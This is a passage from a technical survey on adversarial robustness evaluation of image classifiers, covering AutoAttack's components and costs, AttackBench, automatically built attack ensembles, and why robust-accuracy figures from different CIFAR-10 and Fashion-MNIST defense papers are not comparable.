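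The scoring rule matters as much as the choice of attacks. The three accuracies average 47% and the lowest is 40%, but only two of the ten pictures survive all three attacks, so the robust accuracy is 20%. The separate accuracies are not enough to calculate this figure, because two attacks that each leave 50% accuracy could together leave anything from 0% to 50%. The evaluator therefore has to record which pictures each attack succeeded on.

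Evaluators can measure an attack's strength and its success on different pictures using models they already have. The benefit of covering different failure modes may not show up on those models. An attack may add nothing on ten adversarially trained networks but be the only one that works on an eleventh that masks its gradients. A good suite therefore includes at least one attack that doesn't use gradients, even if it rarely lowers the score.

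The other two considerations, tuning and computing time, are practical. An attack with many settings has to be tuned for each defense, and an evaluator may tune it more thoroughly for some defenses than for others. Computing time limits how many images and models the benchmark can cover.

### What AutoAttack contains

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks with fixed settings, chosen because they work in different ways and need little tuning. They presented the suite as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack. It is still the standard six years later, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the tool that RobustBench currently uses.

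| Part | Runs per picture | Passes per picture | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 iterations | 200 | 89.5 points |
| Targeted Auto-PGD on the DLR loss | 9 runs of 100 iterations | 1,800 | 11.9 points |
| Targeted FAB | 9 runs of 100 iterations | about 1,800 | 58.8 points |
| Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 88.5 points |

A pass is one forward or one backward computation through the network. The last column comes from the results for 49 models without randomness, and gives the largest gap between that part's robust accuracy and the best part's on the same model. (Croce and Hein give about 70 points for the Square Attack, apparently leaving out three models with unusual perturbation limits.)

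Targeted Auto-PGD is the most dependable attack in the suite. It was most often the strongest attack on the colour datasets, and its worst failure was far less severe than those of the other attacks. On datasets with more than ten classes, it targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image.

Auto-PGD on cross-entropy was not the strongest attack in the suite on any of the 49 models, but it takes little compute and did best against randomized defenses. Maximizing cross-entropy keeps lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct class, which helps when the adversarial example has to remain effective despite random variation.

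The suite includes FAB for models on which attacks that maximize a loss fail. AutoAttack uses the targeted version because the untargeted one computes a gradient for every class at each step, which takes too much time and memory on datasets with a hundred or a thousand classes. CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST have only ten classes, so the untargeted version is practical on both.

The suite includes the Square Attack in case a defense masks its gradients. The attack shrinks its squares on a schedule designed for 10,000 queries, but AutoAttack stops at 5,000 without rescaling the schedule, so the search never reaches the smallest squares.

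Randomized defenses need a modified version of the suite. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients for every Auto-PGD step, dropped FAB and used the untargeted DLR loss. Their Square Attack kept a change only if it lowered the average loss over 20 runs of the classifier, and stopped after 1,000 iterations. Like attacks A and B, the two Auto-PGD attacks were nearly equal in strength on a randomized ensemble from 2019, leaving 48.81% and 49.37% accuracy, but the suite lowered accuracy further, to 45.56%.

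### What it costs

An image that survives all four attacks takes about 8,800 forward and backward passes, plus some extra passes that FAB uses to check its results. The Square Attack accounts for more than half of the total, but it uses only forward passes, which take less computation than backward ones.

Most pictures cost less, because once one part has broken a picture the others can skip it. Take Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which has 87.14% clean accuracy. Cross-entropy Auto-PGD runs on those 87.14% of the pictures and leaves 44.75%. Targeted Auto-PGD runs on the 44.75% and leaves at most 44.28% for FAB and the Square Attack. The average per test picture is then at most about

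0.8714 × 200 + 0.4475 × 1,800 + 0.4428 × 6,800 ≈ 4,000 passes,

or less than half the full cost. The order of the attacks doesn't change the final score of a model without randomness, but running the cheap ones first saves time.

More robust models take more computation to test because more pictures go through the whole suite. An undefended network may need fewer than 200 passes per picture, while one with 85% robust accuracy needs about 7,500. This agrees well with Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), who found in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes under an L2 limit.

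If the suite skips images that an earlier attack has already fooled the model on, the later attacks run only on the remaining images, and readers can't tell from the log how strong each would have been alone. Finding out which attacks overlap requires running every attack on every image at least once, as Croce and Hein did for their tables.

### Two models, part by part

Two CIFAR-10 networks show why the suite needs attacks that work differently. The first uses k-winners-take-all, one of the nine defenses in the previous section, and is tested with a perturbation limit ε of 0.031. The second is the weaker of two 2019 networks by Wang and Zhang, tested with ε of 8/255. The PGD row shows ordinary PGD on cross-entropy, which is not part of AutoAttack, with 100 iterations, a step of ε/4 and five restarts.

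| | k-winners-take-all | Wang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 79.28% | 92.82% |
| PGD alone | 36.03% | 69.10% |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 39.99% | 69.62% |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 32.34% | 29.73% |
| Targeted FAB | 79.28% | 29.10% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% | 66.77% |
| All four parts of AutoAttack | 18.50% | 26.93% |

On the k-winners-take-all network, which masks its gradients, the Square Attack did better than every gradient attack. It failed on 2,044 of the 10,000 images, but Auto-PGD, which uses gradients, still broke 194 of those.

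The 18.50% estimate was still far too high. When Croce and Hein reran the Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%. If the gradient-free attacks in a suite beat the gradient-based ones, their budget is probably limiting the result, and a longer run is worth the time.

On the Wang and Zhang network, the Square Attack was nearly as weak as PGD, while targeted Auto-PGD and FAB were both strong. The accuracies under those two attacks were within a point of each other, but each attack succeeded on images that the other missed, and the full suite lowered accuracy 2.17 points further than FAB alone. PGD's weakness here comes mostly from its cross-entropy loss and lack of target classes, so a gradient-free attack doesn't help much.

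Using PGD alone would have given a robust accuracy of about 36% for the first network, twice AutoAttack's figure, and 69% for the second, more than two and a half times AutoAttack's. Also trying a step size of 2ε would have lowered these to 34.19% and 61.03%, still far above AutoAttack's figures.

PGD alone would also have ranked the defenses wrongly. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. With the PGD settings above, the three networks with the highest robust accuracy are a 2020 network by Pang and colleagues (85.73%), one by Zhang and Xu (71.42%), and the Wang and Zhang network. Under AutoAttack, their robust accuracies fall to 0.00%, 36.45% and 26.93%. The best network under AutoAttack, with 59.53%, ranks fifth under PGD.

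The extra attacks added little on the 15 most robust of those 25 networks, where the full suite lowered accuracy by at most 0.30 points more than targeted Auto-PGD alone. An evaluator who already knew that a model had useful gradients could run that one attack and get nearly the same result with about a fifth of the computation. But benchmark designers can't assume that a new defense has useful gradients.

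### AttackBench: which attacks are strongest on equal terms

Papers that introduce attacks usually compare them with older ones on different models, with different budgets and sometimes with faulty code. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to remove these differences. It covers 20 gradient-based attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six public libraries and the attacks' original code. The targets are five CIFAR-10 networks (one undefended and one with masked gradients) and four ImageNet networks. The paper reports more than 800 configurations, or 815 experiments, but the runs it lists add up to 650.

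Every attack gets at most 2,000 passes per picture, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. A wrapper around the network counts the passes, stops the attack at the limit, and keeps the best adversarial example. This helps attacks whose code returns only the last example, which isn't always the best. An attack that needs a fixed ε is run at different values to find the smallest one at which it succeeds, so that it can be compared with attacks that minimize the change directly.

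The score, called optimality, compares an attack with all the others combined:

1. For each picture, take the smallest successful change that any attack in the benchmark found.
2. Use these changes to draw the curve of robust accuracy against ε for an ideal combined attack. Let ε₀ be the point where it reaches zero.
3. Measure the area under that curve from 0 to ε₀, and the area under the tested attack's own curve over the same range. A stronger attack has a smaller area.
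4. Compute optimality = (ρε₀ − area of the tested attack) / (ρε₀ − area of the combined attack), where ρ is the clean accuracy.

Suppose ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 0.1, so ρε₀ is 0.09. If the combined attack's area is 0.030 and the tested attack's area is 0.036, the tested attack's optimality is (0.09 − 0.036)/(0.09 − 0.030) = 0.054/0.060, or 90%. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%. The final score is the average over the networks.

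On CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, targeted Auto-PGD scored highest at 97.6%, followed by untargeted Auto-PGD at 97.5%, Foolbox's BIM at 94.6%, and then AdvLib's PGD. FGSM scored 62.9% and Foolbox's DeepFool 46.8%. Under L2 the leaders were closer together, with Auto-PGD tied at 92.9% with DDN, an attack that adjusts the size of the change separately from its direction. However, Auto-PGD was slower, and under L-infinity it took about two and a half times as long as AdvLib's PGD.

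Implementations of the same attack sometimes differed more than different attacks did. Auto-PGD scored 97.5% under L-infinity with its original code but 77.5% in the ART library. Under L1, the scores were 90.9% and about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the default number of random starting points, which is five in ART and one in the original. Five starts use up AttackBench's budget of passes before the search reaches small values of ε. This is more a mismatch between the default and the budget than a bug, and five starts would do no harm in a benchmark with a fixed ε and no cap on passes.

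Other implementation differences always waste computation. Some versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes when one would be enough. The paper also reports programming errors, including a version of DeepFool in TorchAttacks that can fail when it processes images in batches. Most of the high-scoring implementations come from AdvLib, Foolbox and the original code, so these are safer sources for attacks.

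AttackBench is good evidence for building a suite around Auto-PGD. It is weaker evidence for which attacks to add, because it scores attacks one at a time and leaves out gradient-free attacks. FAB isn't among AttackBench's top five under L-infinity, yet it was the strongest part of AutoAttack on the Wang and Zhang network. No attack scored 100% under any norm, so even the best one missed smaller perturbations that others found.

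### Building a suite automatically

A program can choose the attacks by measuring what each one adds. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, do this with a greedy method called AutoAE:

1. Run every candidate attack, at several numbers of steps, on a set of pictures and record which pictures it breaks.
2. Start with an empty suite.
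3. For every attack and number of steps, divide the number of additional pictures it would break by the steps it would use. Add the one with the highest ratio.
4. Repeat step 3 until nothing breaks another picture or the suite would exceed its total budget.
5. If the same attack appears twice, remove the shorter run.

In the ten-picture table, suppose attacks A and B take 100 steps each and C takes 300. A and B tie for first choice, with five pictures each per 100 steps. Suppose the program picks A. B would then add three pictures for 100 steps, while C would add only one for 300, so the program picks B next. C now adds nothing, so the program stops.

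On the model and pictures used for the construction, the method guarantees a suite whose success rate is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best that any suite from the same candidates could achieve in the same number of steps. The guarantee holds because adding an attack to a large suite never raises the success rate by more than adding it to a smaller part of that suite would. If the best suite broke 50% of the pictures, the guarantee would ensure only about 32%, so AutoAE has to be judged by its results in practice.

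Liu and colleagues gave AutoAE 11 candidates: L-infinity and L2 versions of five attacks, including both forms of Auto-PGD, FAB and Carlini–Wagner, plus DDN for L2. They allowed 1,000 steps in total and used 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They built the L-infinity suite on one adversarially trained network, ranked 49th on the L-infinity leaderboard, and the L2 suite on another, ranked 14th on the L2 leaderboard. They chose weak networks to test whether the suites would still work on stronger ones. The final L-infinity suite contained four attacks and the L2 suite three.

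They then ran the suites unchanged on 45 defenses from RobustBench. For all but one defense, the result was at least as low as those of AutoAttack and CAA, an earlier automatic method that chains attacks so that each starts where the last one stopped. For 29 defenses, it was lower than any previously reported figure.

On 20 CIFAR-10 defenses at 8/255, AutoAE always gave a slightly lower accuracy than AutoAttack. The difference was 0.05 points or less for half of them. The largest was 0.46 points, for a 2021 defense that had 59.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 59.18% under AutoAE. This put it behind a 2019 defense that went from 59.53% to 59.38%, which was the only change in the order of the 20. For leaderboard models, then, AutoAE's main advantage is that it needs less computation. It uses at most 1,000 gradient steps per picture, compared with AutoAttack's 1,900 plus 5,000 queries.

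The saving comes partly from having no gradient-free attack among the candidates. All 45 defenses were top entries on RobustBench, which excludes models with zero gradients, so testing on them couldn't reveal any harm from this omission. On the k-winners-take-all network, a suite of gradient attacks might well have stopped at around 30%. A greedy method can select the Square Attack only if it is among the candidates and at least one of the construction models masks its gradients.

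### Newer and cheaper suites

Scionis and colleagues extend the greedy approach to minimum-norm attacks, using it to raise AttackBench's average optimality per additional pass. Their suites estimate the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, and the evaluator sets the budget. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 passes because running them longer rarely finds a smaller change.

They tested the suites on 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet defenses that were not used to build them. Under L2, a suite with 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13. Under L1, the suites matched or beat it on 8 with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000. Under L-infinity, the norm most CIFAR-10 papers use, they matched or beat it on at most 10 of the 13.

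These counts include ties as well as wins, and AutoAttack was still better for at least three defenses under L-infinity. The best reason to use the new suites is that they produce a full curve with a known amount of computation, whereas AutoAttack would have to run again for every point. The case for switching is weaker for a single L-infinity figure at 8/255. Minimum-norm attacks also generally follow gradients, so these suites need a gradient-free attack added as much as AutoAE does.

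Another alternative, PMA+, combines attacks, one of which uses a loss based on the margin between class probabilities. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) reports that PMA+ is more effective and faster than AutoAttack, but PMA+ too is limited to white-box attacks.

Many evaluators save time by trimming AutoAttack instead. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB, on the grounds that it posed no threat to the models tested, and uses a fixed subset of 2,500 of the 10,000 test images. Its accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. The smaller sample alone could explain that difference, since the standard error at 70% accuracy is about 0.8 points. Comparing models within the paper is still fair because they all face the same attacks and images, but comparing its figures with the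 leaderboard's is not.

Another objection to AutoAttack is that it can be too strong to distinguish between models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses FGSM and PGD instead because AutoAttack pushes nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. But differences in accuracy under a weaker attack partly reflect how well that attack works on each model, not just how robust the model is. Using AutoAttack with a smaller ε would spread out the accuracies without that problem.

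### A default suite for each dataset

AutoAttack with its published settings is the sensible default for CIFAR-10. AutoAE lowers the scores of leading models by only a few hundredths of a point more than AutoAttack does, which doesn't justify losing comparability with RobustBench. The evaluator should then run two more attacks on the images that the model still classifies correctly after AutoAttack, and report their effect separately. The first is a new Square Attack run with 10,000 queries, because a longer run lowered the score of k-winners-take-all. The second is a set of adversarial examples made once on an adversarially trained surrogate. Testing these takes one forward pass per image for each defense, so they are worth including even if they rarely succeed.

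Fashion-MNIST needs a different balance of attacks. None of the suites above has published results on it, and the closest evidence comes from the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested at a perturbation limit of 0.3. Square Attack was the strongest attack in AutoAttack on eight of these networks and tied for strongest on the ninth, where accuracy fell to zero. On those eight, accuracy was 0.6 to 5.6 points lower under Square Attack than under targeted Auto-PGD, and the full suite lowered it by at most another 0.14 points. The untargeted versions of FAB and of Auto-PGD on the DLR loss often did better than the targeted versions on these networks. With five restarts, untargeted FAB beat targeted FAB on eight of the nine.

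Fashion-MNIST images contain more grey than MNIST digits, and their usual perturbation limits are smaller, so the pattern seen on MNIST may not hold. The safest course is to strengthen the attacks that did well on MNIST and keep targeted Auto-PGD.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 1 run | 5 restarts |
| Auto-PGD on DLR, untargeted | – | 5 restarts |
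| Auto-PGD on DLR, targeted | 9 targets | 9 targets |
| FAB | 9 targets | Untargeted, 5 restarts |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries, then 10,000 on survivors | 3 runs of 10,000 queries |
| Examples from a surrogate | 1 set | 1 set |

Each Auto-PGD and FAB run has 100 iterations. A Fashion-MNIST image that withstands every attack takes roughly 39,000 passes, more than four times as many as under AutoAttack. The Square Attack accounts for about three quarters of them. This is practical for the small networks that evaluators often use on this dataset. With a larger network, they can cut the Square Attack to one run, which reduces the total to about 19,000.

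## Why results from different defense papers do not compare

Researchers often choose their own attacks and settings when they evaluate a defense, whereas AutoAttack and similar suites run the same test on every model. Two papers can therefore both report "robust accuracy on CIFAR-10" after measuring different things, so the higher figure doesn't reliably indicate the better defense.

### Forty-nine published models under one test

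In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, mostly from recent conference papers, and compared the results with the accuracies the models' developers had reported. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy for all but one model. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8, and one MNIST model fell from 64.25% to zero. The exception was Qin and colleagues' network, whose developers had run the 180 restarts of PGD mentioned earlier.

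Twenty-five of the models are CIFAR-10 networks tested at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, so their reported ranking can be compared with their ranking under AutoAttack. The table shows the ten with the highest reported accuracy, named after the researchers who developed them.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Reported | Rank | AutoAttack | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25% | 68.7% | 1 | 36.45% | 17 |
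| Wang and Zhang, first network | 92.82% | 66.9% | 2 | 26.93% | 22 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 62.5% | 3 | 59.53% | 1 |
| Zhang and Wang | 89.98% | 60.6% | 4 | 36.64% | 16 |
| Wang and Zhang, second network | 92.80% | 58.6% | 5 | 29.35% | 21 |
| Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 58% | 6 | 53.42% | 4 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 87.11% | 57.4% | 7 | 54.92% | 3 |
| Kim and Wang | 91.51% | 57.23% | 8 | 34.22% | 19 |
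| Alayrac and colleagues | 86.46% | 56.3% | 9 | 56.03% | 2 |
| Pang and colleagues | 80.89% | 55.0% | 10 | 43.48% | 11 |

The network with the highest published figure ranked 17th of the 25 under AutoAttack. Four of the top five by published figure ranked 16th or lower, and the network that ranked first under AutoAttack had a published figure 6 points below the highest. Of the 300 possible pairs of networks, 96, or almost a third, change order under AutoAttack.

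Running the original attacks for longer would probably not have prevented this. For each of the five networks in the table that fell by more than 20 points, the reported figure is within 4 points of what Auto-PGD finds when it maximizes cross-entropy, and for four of them the reported figure is lower. The developers' attacks were therefore about as strong as a good attack on cross-entropy can be. The large drops appeared when Croce and Hein changed the loss and tried one target class at a time.

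Accuracy changed by less than 6 points for sixteen of the 25 networks, with an average drop of 3.0. Among these sixteen, only 9 of the 120 pairs changed order, and the reported figures in each of those pairs were at most 1.7 points apart. For example, the networks by Rice, Hendrycks and Alayrac and their colleagues had reported accuracies of 58%, 57.4% and 56.3%, which became 53.42%, 54.92% and 56.03%, reversing their order. The other nine networks fell by between 11.5 and 40 points, and each of the remaining 87 reversals involves at least one of them.

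Readers could not have identified a network's group from the name of its training method, since the two Wang and Zhang networks also came from a form of adversarial training. Clean accuracy was a better clue. Eight of the nine networks that fell sharply had a clean accuracy above 89%, while only one of the other sixteen did, and its developers had used extra training data. In 2020, a defense that seemed robust with almost no loss of clean accuracy was usually less robust than it seemed. The 89% threshold is no longer a useful clue, because the best adversarially trained networks now exceed 93%.

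Some of the difference has causes other than the attacks. Some of the original results came from only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein retrained networks with the developers' code when the originals were unavailable. These two factors could explain some of the 3-point drops, but are unlikely to explain drops of 20 or 40 points.

Randomized defenses did worse. Croce and Hein ran nine evaluations of them on CIFAR-10, using a version of AutoAttack modified to average over the randomness. All nine results were below the reported figures, seven by more than 10 points. JEM-10, for example, fell from 47.6% to 9.92% at 8/255.

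### The choices that change a figure

Most of the choices that differ between papers raise the reported robust accuracy, because an attack finds fewer adversarial examples when it runs for less time, uses less information about the model, or is limited to smaller perturbations.

| What the researchers did | Effect on the published figure |
|---|---|
| Ran one attack, or several similar ones | Higher |
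| Used few steps or restarts | Higher, often by a few points |
| Maximized only cross-entropy | Higher, by anything from nothing to tens of points |
| Set a smaller limit, or applied it to normalized pixels | Higher |
| Gave the attacker less knowledge | Usually higher |
| Attacked a sample of the test images | Higher or lower, by chance |
| Left out images the model already got wrong | Higher |
| Counted rejected images as correct | Higher |
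| Reported the attack's success rate | A low figure now means a robust model |

The effect of the number of steps depends on the model and the norm. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* tests a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators and start in a random state. Under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, its accuracy was 79.80% against PGD with 10 steps and 76.10% against PGD with 100 steps. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, the same increase in steps lowered accuracy only from 82.32% to 82.11%. A paper that stopped at 10 steps would have overstated accuracy by 3.7 points under the L-infinity limit and by about 0.2 points under the L2 limit.

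A difference in the perturbation limit usually matters more. JEM-10's reported results were 72.6% at 4/255 and 47.6% at 8/255, so a reader who overlooked the limit could be wrong by 25 points. The pixel-scale error described earlier has the same effect as a smaller limit, but readers can't see it in the paper.

An attacker with less knowledge usually does worse, though masked gradients can reverse this. The oscillator network kept 76.63% accuracy on average under the randomized version of AutoAttack, which uses the network's gradients, but only 70.59% under PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 without access to the oscillator network.

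Leaving out images that the model already misclassifies amounts to dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy. This raises every figure, most of all for models with low clean accuracy. In the table above, the network by Pang and colleagues has 43.48% robust accuracy, and the one by Mądry and colleagues has 44.04%. Dividing by their clean accuracies of 80.89% and 87.14% gives 53.8% and 50.5%, which puts the network by Pang and colleagues ahead. Both measures are valid, but robust accuracy describes how often a model is right under attack, while the divided figure describes how much of its clean accuracy it keeps.

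An attack success rate is easy to convert if the paper gives the clean accuracy and counts only correctly classified images:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate).

AutoAttack's success rate against Mądry and colleagues' network is 49.5% when only images the network originally classified correctly are counted. If images it misclassified from the start also count as successes, the rate is 55.96%, and the robust accuracy is 100% minus that rate. A targeted success rate can't be converted to robust accuracy in either way, because an attack that aims at "dog" and produces "horse" counts as a failure even though the classifier has made a mistake.

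Detectors can reject an image instead of labeling it, and researchers score rejections in different ways. Suppose a defense receives 100 attacked images, labels 50 correctly, rejects 30 and mislabels 20. Its accuracy is 50% if rejections count as failures, 80% if they count as successes, and 71% (50 out of 70) if the researchers leave them out. Without the rejection rate, a reader can't calculate the other two figures from any one of these.

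Papers also differ in how they combine the results of several attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* takes the geometric mean of the accuracies under FGSM and PGD and divides it by clean accuracy. A model with 80% clean accuracy, 40% under FGSM and 10% under PGD would have a geometric mean of 20% and a final score of 25%, although its robust accuracy in the sense used here is at most 10%.

### Eight papers, eight tests

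Recent papers still differ in these ways. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on clean images for the first 20 of 100 passes through the data and switches to adversarial training for the rest. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove the perturbation before classification, which is known as purification, by compressing the image at low resolution and then rebuilding it step by step. The table lists these two with other work from this and earlier sections. A dash stands in place of an image count.

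| Work | Data and limit | Attacks | Images | What the attacker has | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmood and colleagues, 2020 (BUZz-8) | CIFAR-10, 0.05 | MIM on a surrogate | 1,000 | Training data and the defense's labels | 92.6%, counting rejections as correct |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 10,000 | Weights | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack | – | Weights | 74.97% |
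| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10, 8/255, but 10/255 for one attack | FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, Carlini–Wagner, AutoAttack | – | Weights | 36.21% under AutoAttack |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack, PGD with averaged gradients | 512 | At least the classifier's weights | 72.85% under AutoAttack |
| Durgule, 2026 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 and 0.2 | PGD, 3 runs of 20 steps | 10,000 | Weights | 68.24% at 0.2 |
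| *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, 2026 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Auto-PGD with 40 steps, Square Attack | 2,500 | Gradients of two stand-ins, plus queries | 76.4% |
| *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Randomized AutoAttack, PGD, Square Attack, transfer | – | Weights for the main figure | 76.63% |

The figures range from 36% to 93%, and the highest comes from the attacker with the least access. Even the six papers that use 8/255 on CIFAR-10 differ in their attacks, the number of images or the attacker's access.

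Some figures can't be compared even within one paper. Wang and colleagues' results table has columns headed PGD-20, PGD-100 and AA (AutoAttack), but the appendix gives a perturbation limit of 10/255 for PGD-100 and 8/255 for the other two. Their plain adversarially trained network scores 40.88%, 32.23% and 36.23% in these columns. A reader who missed the different limits could conclude that 80 extra steps lowered the score by nearly 9 points and that PGD is a stronger attack than AutoAttack. At the rough rate of 3.4 points per level from the section on perturbation limits, the two extra levels would account for about 7 points of the 8.65-point drop from PGD-20 to PGD-100.

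Their MNIST results vary the perturbation limit even more. FGSM uses 16/255, PGD-20 uses 32/255, and PGD-100 and AutoAttack use 64/255. The adversarially trained network keeps 96.85% accuracy under PGD-20 and 48.74% under AutoAttack, but AutoAttack's limit is twice as large, so the 48-point gap can't be attributed to the choice of attack alone.

A baseline in a defense paper can also differ from the published network of the same name. Croce and Hein tested the original network trained with TRADES, a 2019 form of adversarial training, and measured 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% under AutoAttack at a limit of 0.031. The TRADES network that Wang and colleagues trained has 72.07% clean accuracy and 19.61% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The slightly larger limit explains perhaps 0.3 points of the difference under AutoAttack, and the rest must come mainly from the architecture and the training.

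Adding the clean-image phase raised this TRADES network to 21.91%, above the baseline next to it in the table but still 31 points below the original. A paper's own baselines can show whether an addition helps under that paper's training set-up, and Wang and colleagues' results are reasonable evidence that theirs does. But beating "TRADES" in one paper doesn't show that a method beats the TRADES network in another.

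### AutoAttack is not always the same AutoAttack

Two papers can name the same standard attack suite and still have results that don't compare, because researchers shorten the suite, swap parts of it or run it on fewer images without changing the name.

To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out FAB and uses a quarter of the test images, as described earlier, and also cuts Auto-PGD from 100 steps to 40. The paper explains that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed within a few steps, and notes that Bartoldson and colleagues' published code also uses 40 steps and omits FAB. It acknowledges that the shorter attack misses some borderline images, and estimates that its figures are about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's.

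Subtracting half a point from each figure would not correct them. Three of the paper's undefended baselines appear to be leaderboard networks that other papers also list:

| Baseline | Shortened AutoAttack | Standard AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 67.7% | 67.73% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 71.3% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 74.1% | 73.71% |

All three baselines are adversarially trained, and are undefended only in the sense that they lack the paper's own addition. The differences, roughly 0.0, 0.6 and 0.4 points, combine the effect of the shorter attack with sampling error, which differs from network to network.

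The paper's own defense is harder to evaluate. It replaces the last layer with a rule that assigns each image to the nearest class centre, and it computes those centres partly from the other images in the same batch. Small changes can make the centres jump, so ordinary gradient attacks on the full system are unreliable. The paper therefore runs Auto-PGD on the original classifier and on a smoothed version of the defense, then tests the resulting images on the real defense. It also runs the Square Attack directly on the real defense.

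That is a sensible way to attack such a system, but it makes the defense's best figure, 76.4%, not quite comparable with the baseline's 74.1%, even though the settings match. Auto-PGD used exact gradients for the baseline and only approximate ones for the defense, so part of the 2.3-point gain may come from the approximation.

The randomized version of AutoAttack differs even more from the standard one. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* describes it as dropping the Square Attack as well as FAB, leaving only the two Auto-PGD attacks. The paper lists its 76.63% under the randomized version in the same column as 73.71% and 75.28% for two adversarially trained networks under the standard version. It labels the protocols and warns that the results are not directly comparable, but someone who copies the column into another paper may leave out the warning.

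The ranking here depends on the choice of attack. The oscillator network ranks first with an accuracy of 76.63% but last with its 70.59% under the transfer attack. Counting an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in the paper would give 70.59% or less. According to the paper, stronger attacks may lower the result further.

Both 76.4% and 76.63% are higher than the probable CIFAR-10 record of about 75% given in an earlier section. They are not reasons to revise that figure, because neither comes from standard AutoAttack on a single network with usable gradients.

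Purification defenses are slow to attack because each image needs its own optimization. Lin and colleagues follow earlier work on purification and run AutoAttack on 512 randomly chosen test images, so each image counts for about 0.2 percentage points. Their method scores 72.85%, the same as one earlier purification method and one image below another, which scores 73.05%. The same table includes adversarially trained networks with leaderboard scores measured on all 10,000 test images. One of these networks scores 71.07%, and the 1.8-point lead over it is smaller than the sampling error of a 512-image test.

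Their main result, 72.85%, also depends on a second defense. It comes from placing their purification method in front of Cui and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which reaches 67.73% on its own. With an ordinary classifier, the purification method reaches 55.27%. Someone comparing purification methods would need to know which classifier each was tested with. Lin and colleagues list an earlier purification defense by Nie and colleagues at 70.64%, while *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* lists it at 71.29%, probably because Nie and colleagues tested more than one classifier.

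Lin and colleagues also compared AutoAttack with a version of PGD that averages its gradients. Results for adversarially trained networks differed less between the two attacks than results for purification methods did. This is consistent with Croce and Hein's re-test, where the published figures for randomized models were the least reliable.

### Comparisons that still hold

The simplest valid comparison is between two results from the unmodified AutoAttack, with the same norm and perturbation limit, on the full test set, for ordinary networks without randomness. It matters little if the two results come from separate papers. The leaderboard consists largely of such results.

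Without a common test, how far a reported gap can be trusted depends on its size and the kind of defense. Sixteen of the CIFAR-10 networks in Croce and Hein's re-test lost less than 6 points, and any two of them whose reported figures differed by more than 1.7 points stayed in the same order. This suggests that a gap of 5 points between two conventional adversarially trained networks at the same limit is probably real, though this is only a rough guide because the sixteen were identified by their re-test results. When the other nine networks are included, even a lead of almost 30 points can be reversed. Wang and Zhang reported 66.9% for their first network and Jang and colleagues reported 37.40% for theirs, but AutoAttack gave 26.93% and 34.95%.

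Results from different tests can also show which model is more robust, if the model with the lower accuracy had the easier test. Wang and colleagues' plain adversarially trained network kept 40.88% accuracy under PGD with 20 steps at 8/255, while Mądry and colleagues' network kept 44.04% under AutoAttack at the same limit. A stronger attack could only lower the 40.88%, and AutoAttack did lower it to 36.23%. Mądry and colleagues' figure is also an upper bound, but later attack suites have lowered such networks' figures by less than half a point. Their network is therefore very likely more robust, and a reader could have concluded this without the 36.23% result. If the lower figure had come from the harder test, the comparison would not have shown which network was more robust.

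A comparison is conclusive when one network's proven lower bound on robust accuracy is higher than the other networks' upper bounds. Croce and Hein re-tested nine MNIST networks, including one by Zhang and colleagues with a verified lower bound of 93.32% at a perturbation limit of 0.3. The other eight scored at most 92.83% against AutoAttack, which is an upper bound on their robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' network is therefore the most robust of the nine on that test set, and no future attack can change that. Another network had the highest reported robust accuracy, 97.35%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 90.85%.

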